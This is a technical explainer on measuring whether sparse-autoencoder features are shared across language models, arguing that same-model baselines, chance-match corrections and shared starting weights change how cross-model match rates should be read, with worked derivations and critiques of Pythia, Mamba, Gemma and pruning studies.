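The formula for the error at the layer applies to any SAE with decoder directions of length one, so the reasoning carries over to language models. The percentages don't, because Li's SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, and those at DINOv2's layer 6 had 9% of their latents active on every token, compared with 0.4% in Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAEs on GPT-2. Li also did not test TopK SAEs.

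Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues report match rates of 30% to 75% for language models, but it remains unclear what share of the matched latents would pass a test like Li's. The masking results on GPT-2 don't show this, because they come from deleting latents within one SAE and don't compare a latent with its match in another. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a benchmark, under review in 2026, that judges matches across seeds by removing latents and by substituting one for another.

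## How does a same-model baseline change the meaning of a cross-model match rate?

Suppose 40% of the latents in an SAE trained on model A have a counterpart in an SAE trained on model B. The same-model baseline is the share that would have a counterpart in a second SAE trained on model A. If that baseline is only 50%, half of the latents would go unmatched even without a change of model, so the 60% unmatched across models shouldn't all be attributed to features that model B lacks. The following derivation uses invented numbers to show how far the baseline changes the conclusion and which assumptions the new conclusion needs.

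### From a match rate to a share of features

For latent $i$ of the first SAE, let $p_i$ be the chance that it reappears in a second SAE trained independently on model A. (The reappearance rate estimates this chance.) Let $u_i$ be 1 if model B has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Assume for now that latents never match by chance, and that an SAE on model B recovers a feature model B has as reliably as a second SAE on model A would. The latent then has a counterpart in model B's SAE with probability $p_i$ if $u_i = 1$, and never if $u_i = 0$. Over $n$ latents, the expected same-model rate $S$ and cross-model rate $C$ are

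$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i u_i$$

and their ratio is

$$\frac{C}{S} = \frac{\sum p_i u_i}{\sum p_i}$$

With a same-model match rate of $S = 0.50$ and a cross-model match rate of $C = 0.40$, the ratio $C/S$ is 0.80. So model B has 80% of the features, not 40%, when each latent is weighted by its chance of reappearing. A latent with a 90% chance counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance.

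The plain share, in which every latent counts once, could be quite different. Suppose half of the latents always reappear and the other half never do, so $S = 0.50$. For $C$ to be 0.40, model B must have the features of four-fifths of the reliable latents, which make up 40% of the dictionary. The unreliable half would go unmatched whether model B had their features or not, so the plain share could be anywhere from 0.40, if model B has none of those features, to 0.90, if it has all of them.

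No other mix of probabilities gives a wider range. The plain share can't be below $C$, because every match requires a shared feature. The gap $S - C$ is the average of $p_i(1 - u_i)$, which can't exceed the share of latents whose features model B lacks. The plain share therefore lies between $C$ and $1 - (S - C)$, a range whose width is $1 - S$ whatever the cross-model rate. In every row of this table the ratio is 0.80:

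| Same-model rate | Cross-model rate | Lowest plain share | Highest plain share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The choice of SAE alone therefore limits what a cross-model comparison can establish. The 42% overlap on Pythia-160M would leave a range 58 percentage points wide. The ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, with 81% stable latents, would leave a range of at most about 23 points, but they also reconstruct the model's activations less well.

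Some researchers subtract the baseline instead of dividing by it. In this derivation, the difference $S - C$, here 0.10, is a minimum for the share of features that model B lacks. For each Pythia latent, Wang and colleagues take the correlation with its best match in Mamba and subtract the correlation with its best match in a second Pythia model trained from another seed. They do this because latents for simple things, such as a single token, reach higher correlations than latents for complex things in both comparisons, and subtracting cancels this out. But a latent that matches badly in both comparisons also gets a difference near zero, so its feature looks unaffected by the change of architecture even though the baseline was too low for the comparison to show whether it was.

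Training several SAEs on each model helps to separate these cases. Suppose a latent reappears in all nine of the other SAEs on model A and in none of ten on model B. If model B had the feature and its SAEs recovered it 90% of the time, the chance of ten misses would be one in ten billion. For a latent that reappears only 10% of the time on its own model, ten misses would happen about 35% of the time even if model B had the feature. A researcher could report the unadjusted share of stable latents that match and leave the unstable ones undecided. The baseline for the stable latents should come from different SAEs than the ones used to identify them, since latents picked for matching well in one set of runs will usually match a little less well in the next.

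### Matches that happen by chance

Now suppose that a latent without a true counterpart still passes the matching rule with probability $c$. The same-model rate rises from $S$ to $S + (1 - S)c$, and the cross-model rate rises in the same way. Subtracting $c$ from each observed rate leaves the original rate multiplied by $1 - c$, which cancels in the ratio:

$$\frac{C_{obs} - c}{S_{obs} - c} = \frac{C}{S}$$

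If the same-model match rate is 0.50 and the cross-model rate is 0.40, subtracting a chance rate $c$ of 0.10 from both lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.75. The correction works only if $c$ is the same in both comparisons. It also works for average scores if $c$ is the average score of unmatched latents and true matches score equally well within and across models.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated the chance rate $c$ for decoder cosines on Pythia-70M. They rotated one of two dictionaries at random, which preserves the angles between its own vectors but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No pair then reached a cosine of 0.7, so $c$ was effectively zero when that was the threshold for a match. For average cosines, $c$ is well above zero. Liu derives it from the statistics of random unit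 vectors, and the result is within 0.03% of measured values in 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

Setting $c$ with random directions may make it too low, because unrelated latents in trained dictionaries are more alike than random vectors. One of Li's controls is stricter. It uses an SAE trained on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations, so any matches with it come from that covariance and not from features.

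Rotation can't supply a chance rate for activation correlation, the usual measure across models, because it leaves every latent's activations unchanged. To estimate that rate, one could shift one model's activations along the text, so that each token is compared with a different token, and count the remaining matches. Each latent would stay as active as before, but the estimate wouldn't account for matches between different features that often occur together.

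### When one model's autoencoders are less reliable

The derivation so far assumed that SAEs on model B recover shared features as well as SAEs on model A do. To drop this assumption, list every feature that an SAE on either model might learn. Let $a_f$ be the chance that a training run on model A produces a latent for feature $f$, and $b_f$ the same chance for model B. Two independent SAEs on model A both contain the feature with probability $a_f^2$. The expected numbers of matches are therefore

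$$M_{AA} = \sum_f a_f^2 \qquad M_{BB} = \sum_f b_f^2 \qquad M_{AB} = \sum_f a_f b_f$$

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$M_{AB} \leq \sqrt{M_{AA}\, M_{BB}}$$

The expected number of cross-model matches can't exceed the geometric mean of the two same-model match counts. If two SAEs trained on model A share 5,000 latents and two trained on model B share 3,200, the upper limit is $\sqrt{5{,}000 \times 3{,}200} = 4{,}000$.

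With 10,000 latents per dictionary, these are same-model rates of 50% and 32% and a ceiling of 40%, which equals the cross-model rate in the first example. The count can reach the ceiling only if $b_f$ is the same multiple of $a_f$ for every feature, here 0.8. Model B would then have every feature that SAEs on model A can learn, but its SAEs would find each one less often. With baselines on both models, the ratio of matches to the ceiling is 1, so model B may not be missing any of these features, whereas the baseline on model A alone suggested that 20% of them, by weight, were missing.

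However, a ratio below 1 doesn't prove that the models have different features. The two models could have all the same features, but SAEs on model A might find each feature in one half with probability 0.8 and each of the rest with probability 0.2, while SAEs on model B do the reverse. On average, a feature would then contribute 0.34 expected matches to each same-model comparison and 0.16 to the cross-model one, so the ratio would be 0.47. This could happen if the models represent the same features with different strengths, because an SAE lowers its training loss most by learning the features that account for most of the activations.

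### A match rate 27 times the ceiling

An observed count can slightly exceed the ceiling by chance or because matching by threshold isn't transitive. Latent X can match Y, and Y can match Z, even when X and Z are too far apart to match. A count far above the ceiling means the two comparisons weren't alike. Perhaps the matching rule was looser across models, or the SAEs on different models shared something that the SAEs on the same model did not.

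In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied which features survive pruning, the practice of setting some of a model's weights to zero so that it takes fewer resources to run. They trained TopK SAEs on models before and after pruning, and counted two latents as matched if each was the other's nearest neighbour with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on the original model and a lightly pruned one matched on 50% to 80% of latents, while SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds matched on only 1.1% to 3.9%.

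For Gemma 3 1B with 20% of its weights removed by a method called Wanda, the match rate was 83.9%. The same-model rates were 2.7% for the original and 3.5% for the pruned model, so the ceiling for the cross-model rate was about 3.1%. Borobia and colleagues call the same-model rate a "seed-variability floor" and take the large gap above it as confirmation that they measured real effects of pruning. But the same-model rate is a ceiling, because pruning a model can't make its SAE resemble the original's SAE more closely than another SAE on the original does, unless something else links the two.

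The likely link is the starting weights. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 for their comparisons between original and pruned models, so both SAEs probably started from the same random weights, while the same-model pairs started from different ones. They also trained the SAEs on only 1.5 million tokens, so many latents may have stayed close to where they started. This would explain their most surprising finding, that rare latents survived pruning best. After the smallest 30% of Gemma 3's weights were removed, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of latents survived, compared with 14.6% of the most active fifth. Rare latents usually match worst between SAEs trained from different seeds, but they might match best between SAEs with the same starting weights, because a TopK latent hardly changes during training if it is rarely active.

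Shared starting weights also occur outside this study. Paulo and Belrose report that DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

A same-model comparison gives a floor when researchers are measuring change instead of similarity. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper, uses one to study fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further. Researchers often track a model's features during fine-tuning by retraining an SAE at each saved checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's SAE. The control repeats this retraining on the original, unchanged model, so any movement of the latents comes from retraining alone. Some control chains have seven retraining steps, to show how the movement accumulates. The control SAEs inherit their starting weights because the checkpoint SAEs do. Similarly,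 a pruning study with a shared starting seed would need a baseline that shares the seed too.

### An older version of the same correction

Charles Spearman published a correction for measurement error in correlations more than a century ago, and it has the same form as the ratio to the ceiling. If $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation between two noisy measurements, the corrected value is

$$r'_{xy} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

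Here $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are reliabilities, the correlations between repeated measurements of the same quantity.

Csárdi, Franks and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, show how much correcting for measurement noise can matter. Cells make proteins from mRNA copies of their genes. Biologists had found only a modest correlation between mRNA and protein levels across genes, and concluded that at least half of the variation in protein levels arises after the mRNA is made. But two yeast studies measuring mRNA typically correlated with each other at only 0.62, and two measuring protein at 0.57. With measurements this noisy, even a perfect relationship between mRNA and protein would have produced a correlation of about 0.60, and the median observed value was 0.54. After correcting for noise and modelling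 the missing data, Csárdi and colleagues estimated the true correlation at 0.93.

Using repeated measurements within a single study as the baseline could have hidden this. Those repeats correlated at 0.97 for mRNA and 0.93 for protein, which would have put the ceiling on the mRNA-protein correlation at 0.95 and the corrected correlation at only 0.57. Repeats within a study share that study's biases, whereas the mRNA and protein levels being compared nearly always came from different studies. SAEs trained on the same data in the same order are a little like repeats within one study.

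Spearman's correction assumes the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. SAEs that share starting weights violate this, as the pruning case suggests. It also assumes the errors don't depend on the true values. For SAEs they do, because unstable latents tend to be rare and often concern spelling. If two models differ mainly in their rare features, the ratio will overstate how much they share, since it gives those features little weight.

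The corrected value can also be very imprecise. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulates psychological tests whose true correlation is 0.80, and the corrected correlations range from 0.38 to 1.72. SAE match rates, which average over thousands of latents, are usually steadier. In most of Borobia and colleagues' conditions, the standard deviation of the same-model rate across seed pairs was below 0.002. But when the baseline is low, even small errors in the rates can change the ratio a lot. With a same-model rate of 0.03 and a cross-model rate of 0.02, the corrected ratio is 0.50 if the chance rate is 0.01, and 0.33 if it is 0.015.

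### Designing a matched baseline

The simplest adequate design is to train several SAEs on each model and compare every pair. With three SAEs per model, there are three same-model pairs for each model and nine cross-model pairs. The estimate is the average number of cross-model matches divided by the geometric mean of the two same-model averages. *Reduced changes in protein compared to mRNA levels across non-proliferating tissues* extends Spearman's correction to several measurements of each quantity in much the same way, and its estimator can also exceed 1.

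The same-model and cross-model comparisons should differ only in the models compared, so both should use the same measure. A study that matches features across models by activation correlation can't use a published 42% or 75% as its baseline, because those figures come from cosines. It has to measure correlations between same-model SAEs on the same tokens. A single measure can also be reported in different ways. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three figures for SAEs from different seeds: the average cosine with the nearest neighbour, the share of latents whose nearest neighbour exceeds 0.7, and the share that passes Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

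The choice of which latents to filter out matters just as much. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts a latent as alive only if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1, while Lim and colleagues require 100 activations in 1.31 million tokens when they analyse individual latents. Suppose two dictionaries of 10,000 latents share 4,000, and 2,000 latents in each are dead and match nothing. The match rate is 40% of all latents or 50% of live ones. Filtering only the same-model baseline would therefore give a baseline of 0.50 and a cross-model rate of 0.40, as in the first example, even if the models did not differ. Lim and colleagues saw a larger effect in TopK SAEs with 256 active latents per token, where most latents were dead. In those SAEs, 3.4% of all latents were stable, compared with about 16% of live ones.

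The baseline SAEs have to be trained on as many tokens as the SAEs in the cross-model comparison, because reproducibility keeps improving after reconstruction has levelled off. Lim and colleagues counted the latents that matched in both of the other seeds and those that matched in neither. Of these latents, the share that matched in both was 15% at 50 million training tokens and 76% at a billion. If the baseline came from well-trained SAEs and the cross-model comparison used briefly trained ones, the result would look like evidence of a large difference between the models.

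Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the order of the training data fixed. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes their seeds easier to match, and that their experiments don't show whether stable latents would survive a reshuffling. If the SAEs on two models came from different teams using different text, such a baseline would be too high and the ratio too low. *SALVE* (2025), which uses autoencoders to edit what neural networks do, trained ten that differed in both starting weights and data shuffling, and each learned a distinct set of latents. Varying both would also suit a baseline for SAEs trained independently on two models.

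Testing a claim about architecture also requires a second model with the same architecture but a different seed, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison of two Pythia models.

### Pairs that share an autoencoder

The 36 pairs among nine SAEs are not independent measurements, because each SAE belongs to eight of them. If one run turns out badly, all eight of its match rates fall. Suppose each SAE has its own tendency to match well or badly, with variance $\sigma^2$, and a pair's match rate is a constant plus the tendencies of its two members. The variance of the average over all pairs of $m$ SAEs is then $4\sigma^2/m$. Treating the pairs as independent gives $2\sigma^2$ divided by the number of pairs, or $4\sigma^2/(m(m-1))$, which is too small by a factor of $m - 1$. With nine SAEs the factor is eight, so the standard error would be about 2.8 times too small. Real match rates also vary from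 pair to pair for other reasons, which would make the underestimate smaller.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore treats statistics from pairs of seeds as dependent. One practical method is to leave out one SAE at a time, along with every pair it belongs to, and measure how much the final ratio changes. Another is to resample whole SAEs with replacement, skipping any pair that would match an SAE with itself. With three SAEs per model, either method gives only a rough interval.

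Computing the uncertainty over latents would be worse, because it doesn't measure how much the match rate would change if someone trained the SAEs again. With 32,768 latents and a match rate of 42%, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Retraining the SAEs also doesn't account for variation in the models. The notes to *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* mention this limit, since its seeds repeat the SAE training but not the fine-tuning run.

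### Is the extra training worth it?

A same-model baseline requires at least two SAEs per model, where most studies have one, and SAEs for large models take a lot of compute to train. The extra training grows with the number of models rather than the number of comparisons, because each model's baseline can be reused in every comparison that includes it. Ten models can be paired in 45 ways, but ten extra SAEs, one per model, are enough to give both models in every pair a baseline.

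Training only the extra SAEs on less data would make them a poor baseline, because the briefly trained SAEs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* shared few features with the reference. Training every SAE in the study on less data is legitimate, but it would lower the same-model rate and so widen the range of possible plain shares.

Lim and colleagues offer a partial substitute that takes less compute. They predict which latents are stable using six statistics from a single SAE, such as how often and how strongly a latent is active. The most useful statistic is neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Contrary to their expectation, latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the combined predictor ranked the stable one higher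 87% of the time. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M did almost as well on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M as predictors fitted on those models. On GPT-2 it scored 41%, worse than guessing, until they rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads, which raised the score to 77%.

Such a predictor could help a researcher decide which unmatched latents to take seriously, but it can't supply the same-model match rate because it ranks latents without estimating their chance of reappearing. Lim and colleagues also fitted it without the latents that matched in some seeds but not others, and they tested it only on TopK SAEs.

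A high cross-model match rate can show that most features are shared without a same-model baseline, but only if the chance rate is near zero. If 90% of latents match and chance matches are impossible, at least 90% of the features are shared, whatever the same-model rate, because $C$ is the lower limit of the plain share. But if 80% of latents without a true counterpart would still pass the matching rule, an observed 90% guarantees only that half of the features are shared, because $(0.90 - 0.80)/(1 - 0.80) = 0.50$. An average score of 0.90 guarantees even less, because it isn't a share of latents.

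You also can't tell from a high match rate alone whether the SAEs were independent. Borobia and colleagues also trained SAEs from other seeds and published the 2.7%. Without that result, the 83.9% for Gemma 3 would have looked like strong evidence that features survive pruning.

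## What have cross-model studies found when they measured the baseline?

In their 2023 comparison, Bricken and colleagues changed both the transformer and the SAE. A year later, Wang and colleagues ran one comparison in which they changed only the SAE, and others in which they also changed the model's seed or architecture.

### From one Pythia to Mamba

Pythia-160M is a transformer, which uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens. Mamba-130M keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at every token. Both models were trained on the Pile, a text collection, and both have 768 numbers per token in the residual stream. Wang and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the residual stream after each block, giving 12 SAEs for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. Each SAE has 24,576 latents and was trained using ReLU and an L1 penalty.

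Wang and colleagues compared the 294,912 latents in Pythia's 12 SAEs with the latents in three other sets of SAEs: another set on the same Pythia, a set on a Pythia trained from a different seed, and a set on Mamba. They computed each latent's correlation with its best match in each set, using a million tokens of web text.

| What changes | Mean best-match correlation | Shortfall from 1 | Increase in shortfall |
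|---|---|---|---|
| SAE seed only | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| SAE and Pythia's own seed | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| SAE and architecture (Mamba) | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Changing only the SAE seed on a single model produces a shortfall of 0.19, about 73% of the 0.26 shortfall between the transformer and the Mamba model. The 0.74 alone therefore doesn't show that the two models differ in about a quarter of what they learned.

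Other results suggest that many of the matches are real. More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. A latent from layer $l$ of Pythia's 12 layers also usually had its best match at about the same relative depth in Mamba, around layer $2l$ of 24. Chance matches would not be expected to follow this pattern. When Wang and colleagues compared the two models' neurons instead of their latents, they found almost no similarity.

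They repeated the experiment with RWKV-169M, a language model with a third architecture, and got nearly the same results, with slightly lower correlations. They couldn't tell whether the architecture or the SAE training caused the drop. Training a second set of SAEs on RWKV would have helped to separate the two.

### Why 73% isn't a share of the variance

The shortfalls are differences between averages of correlations, so they don't establish that SAE training causes 73% of the difference between Pythia and Mamba, the model's seed 19% and the architecture 8%.

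One problem is that the scale doesn't start at zero. The best of several hundred thousand candidates will correlate somewhat with any latent by chance, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how much. Without a correction, the Mamba score is 0.74/0.81, or 91%, of the same-model score. If latents with no true counterpart scored 0.2 on average, the corrected ratio would be

$$\frac{0.74 - 0.20}{0.81 - 0.20} \approx 0.89$$

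and if they scored 0.5, it would be 0.77.

A latent already at this chance level can't fall further, so the later steps in the table may look too small. Suppose a quarter of Pythia's latents had no counterpart even in the second set of SAEs on the same model. Changing the model's seed could not lower their scores, so the average drop of 0.05 would mean a drop of about 0.067 among the other three-quarters.

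The comparison between the second Pythia and Mamba also used unequal numbers of candidates. Mamba has 24 SAEs, so each Pythia latent had 589,824 possible matches, twice as many as in the second Pythia. With equal numbers, the gap might have been larger than 0.02.

Mamba also has no measured baseline of its own. If SAEs on Mamba are less reproducible than SAEs on Pythia, the highest score to expect across the two models is lower than 0.81. Suppose two sets of SAEs on Mamba had an average best-match correlation of 0.70. The geometric mean of 0.70 and 0.81 is 0.75, so the observed 0.74 would be almost as high as possible. That ceiling strictly applies to counts of matches, not average correlations, so the calculation only illustrates how much the missing baseline could matter.

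Chance differences between training runs also matter more than the averages suggest. For each Pythia latent, Wang and colleagues took the best-match correlation in Mamba and subtracted the best-match correlation in the second Pythia. More than 60% of the differences were near zero, and 90% lay between −0.22 and 0.14. When a difference is positive, the latent has a better match in Mamba than in another Pythia. This is probably because the second Pythia or its SAEs happened to represent the feature less well, or because Mamba's extra candidates supplied a better match, rather than because the architecture changed. If chance can raise a latent's difference by 0.14, it can presumably lower it by as much, so a difference of −0.14 is poor evidence that Mamba represents the feature differently.

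The 0.81 baseline comes from ReLU SAEs that differ only in their seed, so it may be too high for TopK SAEs or for SAEs from two different research teams.

The result supports the claim that replacing Pythia with Mamba lowered the average match only a little more than replacing it with another Pythia did, but not the stronger claim that Pythia and Mamba differ in a quarter of their features.

### Simple features match better

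An average best-match correlation also depends on the kinds of latents the SAEs contain. Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs by hand and found that those with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or word ending. Pairs with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 tended to respond to more complex patterns. Below about 0.2, most latents had no discernible meaning.

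To test this more systematically, they gave GPT-4o the ten text samples that activated each latent most strongly and had it rate the latent's complexity. A rating of 1 meant a single token, 3 meant something like website addresses, and 5 meant a theme uniting very different contexts. More complex latents had lower correlations with their best matches in the second Pythia and in Mamba.

The relationship was weaker between two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia. Differences between the models therefore probably explain part of the low correlations, because complex features would match about as badly within one model as across two if they were merely harder for SAEs to learn consistently. Wang and colleagues suggest that two latents can respond to the same theme but be most active on different examples. Two SAEs on one model are trained on the same activations, so their latents are less likely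 to differ in this way. If so, two models can both have a complex feature and still differ in how strongly each example activates it.

Subtracting the second Pythia's score removes this effect, which is appropriate for a question about architecture. But if the question is whether two models in general learn the same features, the subtraction discards part of the answer.

The mix of simple and complex latents can also change a score without any change in the models. Correlations fell in later layers, where latents are more complex, so a study of late layers alone would report lower agreement than one of early layers. Correlations were also higher when Wang and colleagues searched Pythia for matches to Mamba's latents than when they searched Mamba for matches to Pythia's, even though the first search had only half as many candidates per latent. They attribute this to Mamba's larger proportion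 of simple latents.

### A cross-model score of 0.70 and a same-model score of 0.376

Lan and colleagues also reported both kinds of comparison, but their two sets of results are hard to reconcile. They paired latents by activation correlation and scored only the pairs that passed their filters, which were between 10% and 30% of the pairs in most of their main comparisons.

Their main measure was singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It gave 0.70 for layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. Representational similarity analysis gave only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. The 0.70 and 0.195 scores are compatible because linear combinations of the decoder directions can line up even if the distances between latents differ in the two models.

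Lan and colleagues compared SAEs trained on the same model, Pythia-70M, from two seeds. The average SVCCA between SAEs on the same layer was 0.376, while the score for two different Gemma models was nearly twice as high. A model can't be less similar to itself than two different models are to each other, so the gap must come from something other than model similarity. The higher score also gives no reason to think that the Gemma models share everything their SAEs could reveal.

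The two scores come from different models and from SAEs of very different quality. As in their tests of dictionary size, Lan and colleagues trained the Pythia SAEs on only 100 million tokens, and few pairs remained after filtering. The 0.70 score is also from a single high-scoring pair of layers, whereas 0.376 is an average over layers.

Judging by Lan and colleagues' other comparisons, short training is the likely reason for the low score. They matched their own SAEs on Pythia-70M with EleutherAI's public SAEs on that model, which had the same dictionary size but were trained on about 80 times as much data. There was some similarity at layers 1, 3 and 5 but almost none at layers 2 and 4. The SAEs also differed in training text and $k$, but the language model was the same, so SVCCA can be near zero without any difference between models.

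With better SAEs, scores for closely related models are much higher. Layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B and the same layer of its instruction-tuned version had an SVCCA of 0.84, and SAEs from two seeds on the one-layer story model reached 0.94 after filtering. Neither score is the right baseline for Gemma 2, but both suggest that the right one is well above 0.376. If so, the 0.70 would fall below the baseline instead of far above it.

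### What the matched baseline would have needed

A matched baseline for the Gemma pair would require training a second SAE for each model, on layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. Each should use the published SAE's training recipe with a new seed, because all the Gemma Scope SAEs reportedly started from the same seed.

The number of pairs has to match too, because SVCCA gives higher scores by chance when it has fewer pairs to fit. Lan and colleagues' tests on groups of related latents show the effect. These compare layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M:

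| Group | Latents | SVCCA | SVCCA after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

All six groups score far above their shuffled versions, so the pairing is clearly informative. But the shuffled score triples from the largest group to the smallest, so scores of 0.83 for emotions and 0.59 for time don't establish that the two models represent emotions more similarly than time. In a similar test on two Gemma models, a group of 21 country latents scored 0.39, not significantly better than its shuffled score of 0.17.

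A baseline should also use more text than the 22,500 tokens on which Lan and colleagues computed the Gemma correlations. A latent that is active 50 times per million tokens would be active about once in that sample, and two such latents active only on the same token would have a correlation of 1. Lan and colleagues got similar scores for Pythia with 90,000 tokens, but such a latent would still be active only four or five times. It would be active about 50 times in the million tokens that Wang and colleagues used.

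Studies should report the share of pairs that survive filtering in the matched baseline, as well as their similarity score. If 20% of pairs survived between the two Gemma models, a survival rate of 25% between two SAEs on Gemma-2-2B would have very different implications from a rate of 70%, yet the SVCCA could be the same in both cases.

### Do models agree up to a rotation?

A third set of results seems to show much stronger agreement between models. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* and an accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann (2026) argues that independently trained models learn the same features in coordinate systems that differ by a random rotation. The main test uses nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds, with one SAE per model at each of seven places in the residual stream.

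The SAEs' decoder directions looked almost identical across models. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. But from the third of the six layers onward, an SAE from one model had negative explained variance on another model's activations, so it did worse than always predicting the average activation.

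McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree across models while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But an SAE reconstructs its own input, so its encoder and decoder must use the same coordinates, and rotating the activations should rotate the decoder directions too.

After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, a direction's cosine with its original is close to zero. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, eight times the number of dimensions, so the best match by chance would have a cosine of only about 0.18.

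McCann tested the rotations and found that they were indeed indistinguishable from random ones. That makes the cosines above 0.9 harder to explain.

Something other than the models must have made the decoders alike, and the obvious candidate is shared starting weights. This is an inference, because McCann doesn't state the SAEs' seeds or how they were initialised, but it fits how little training the SAEs had. Each learned from 65,536 tokens (256 sequences of 256), less than a thousandth of what Lan and colleagues used for SAEs they considered under-trained.

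One can work out how little the decoders would have to move. Suppose two latents start with the same direction of length one, and training adds to each a change of length $r$. If the changes are at right angles to the starting direction and to each other, the cosine between the trained directions is

$$\frac{1}{1 + r^2}$$

A cosine of 0.92 gives $r \approx 0.29$, so each latent would have turned only about 16 degrees from where it started.

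Even on a single model, SAEs with different starting weights are very unlikely to reach such cosines so early, because Liu found, in tests that included Pythia-70M, that decoders become similar only long after reconstruction converges.

A decoder that has barely changed from its starting weights can still reconstruct activations well. Wang and colleagues point out that SAEs with suitable starting weights have almost no reconstruction error before any training. They start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and give each of the $n$ decoder directions a length of $\sqrt{2d/n}$ in $d$ dimensions. Each ReLU latent is then active on about half of all inputs, and the random contributions add up to roughly the original vector. This requires enough directions, but they don't have to correspond to features of the model.

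### Why the transfer failed, and what the rotation fixed

The transfer is expected to fail because the encoder's directions and biases fit one model's coordinates. When the encoder receives activations in unrelated coordinates, the wrong latents become active and add the wrong directions to the reconstruction. The SAE's bias also reflects the average activation of the model it was trained on, which adds more error on a different model.

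McCann then estimated the rotation between each pair of models. If $A_0$ and $A_N$ hold the two models' activations on the same tokens, after subtracting their averages, the orthogonal Procrustes method finds the matrix

$$R = \arg\min_{O} \lVert A_N O - A_0 \rVert_F$$

where $O$ must be orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles. The notation $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ stands for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Applying $R$ to the second model's activations before passing them to the first model's SAE raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

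One of McCann's controls casts doubt on this apparent evidence that the models share their features. On a small transformer trained to match brackets, the SAEs reconstructed random Gaussian noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Activations from other bracket models scored between 0.976 and 0.990 after rotation. McCann uses the noise result to show how badly the transfer failed before rotation, but it also implies that most of the recovered score requires only the right covariance. A rotation could achieve that by lining up the main directions of variation in two models, even if their individual features didn't match.

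Comparing the activations of individual latents is a better test. McCann ran both models' activations on the same tokens through one SAE, with and without first rotating the second model's activations, and measured how strongly each latent's activity correlated between the two models. On Pythia-70M, the average correlation was almost zero without the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it, depending on the layer. The share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%.

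Because both models pass through the same SAE, variation between SAE training runs can't add to the difference. The models do agree, but much less than cosines above 0.9 suggest. The numbers also can't be compared with Wang and colleagues' 0.76 for two Pythia models, which took each latent's best match from twelve layers. McCann's test compared each latent only with itself, after a map that could only rotate. A more flexible map might have raised the correlations, and the briefly trained SAE may have few meaningful latents.

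A same-model baseline would have revealed the problem with the decoder cosines. If two SAEs trained on the same Pythia-70M model from different starting weights had an average best cosine near 0.18 after 65,536 tokens, cosines of 0.92 across models could not have come from the models. Borobia and colleagues' pruning experiments showed the same pattern. Retraining McCann's SAEs from different seeds, or comparing each decoder with its own starting weights, would directly test whether shared starting weights explain the high cosines.

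McCann rightly warns that decoder cosine alone is not enough to establish shared features, but is wrong to present the high cosines as a replication of earlier work on universality. Bricken and colleagues and Lan and colleagues paired latents across models by their activations, which avoids the problem of rotated coordinates. It also makes shared starting weights much less likely to inflate their results, because similar weights applied to unrelated coordinates don't produce similar activations.

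### When the model matters more than the autoencoder

The Pythia results suggest that SAE training can matter more than the choice of model, but a study of image models seems to find the reverse. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on five vision transformers of the same size, which had learned from images by four different methods. All the SAEs used activations from the same image collection, ImageNet-1K.

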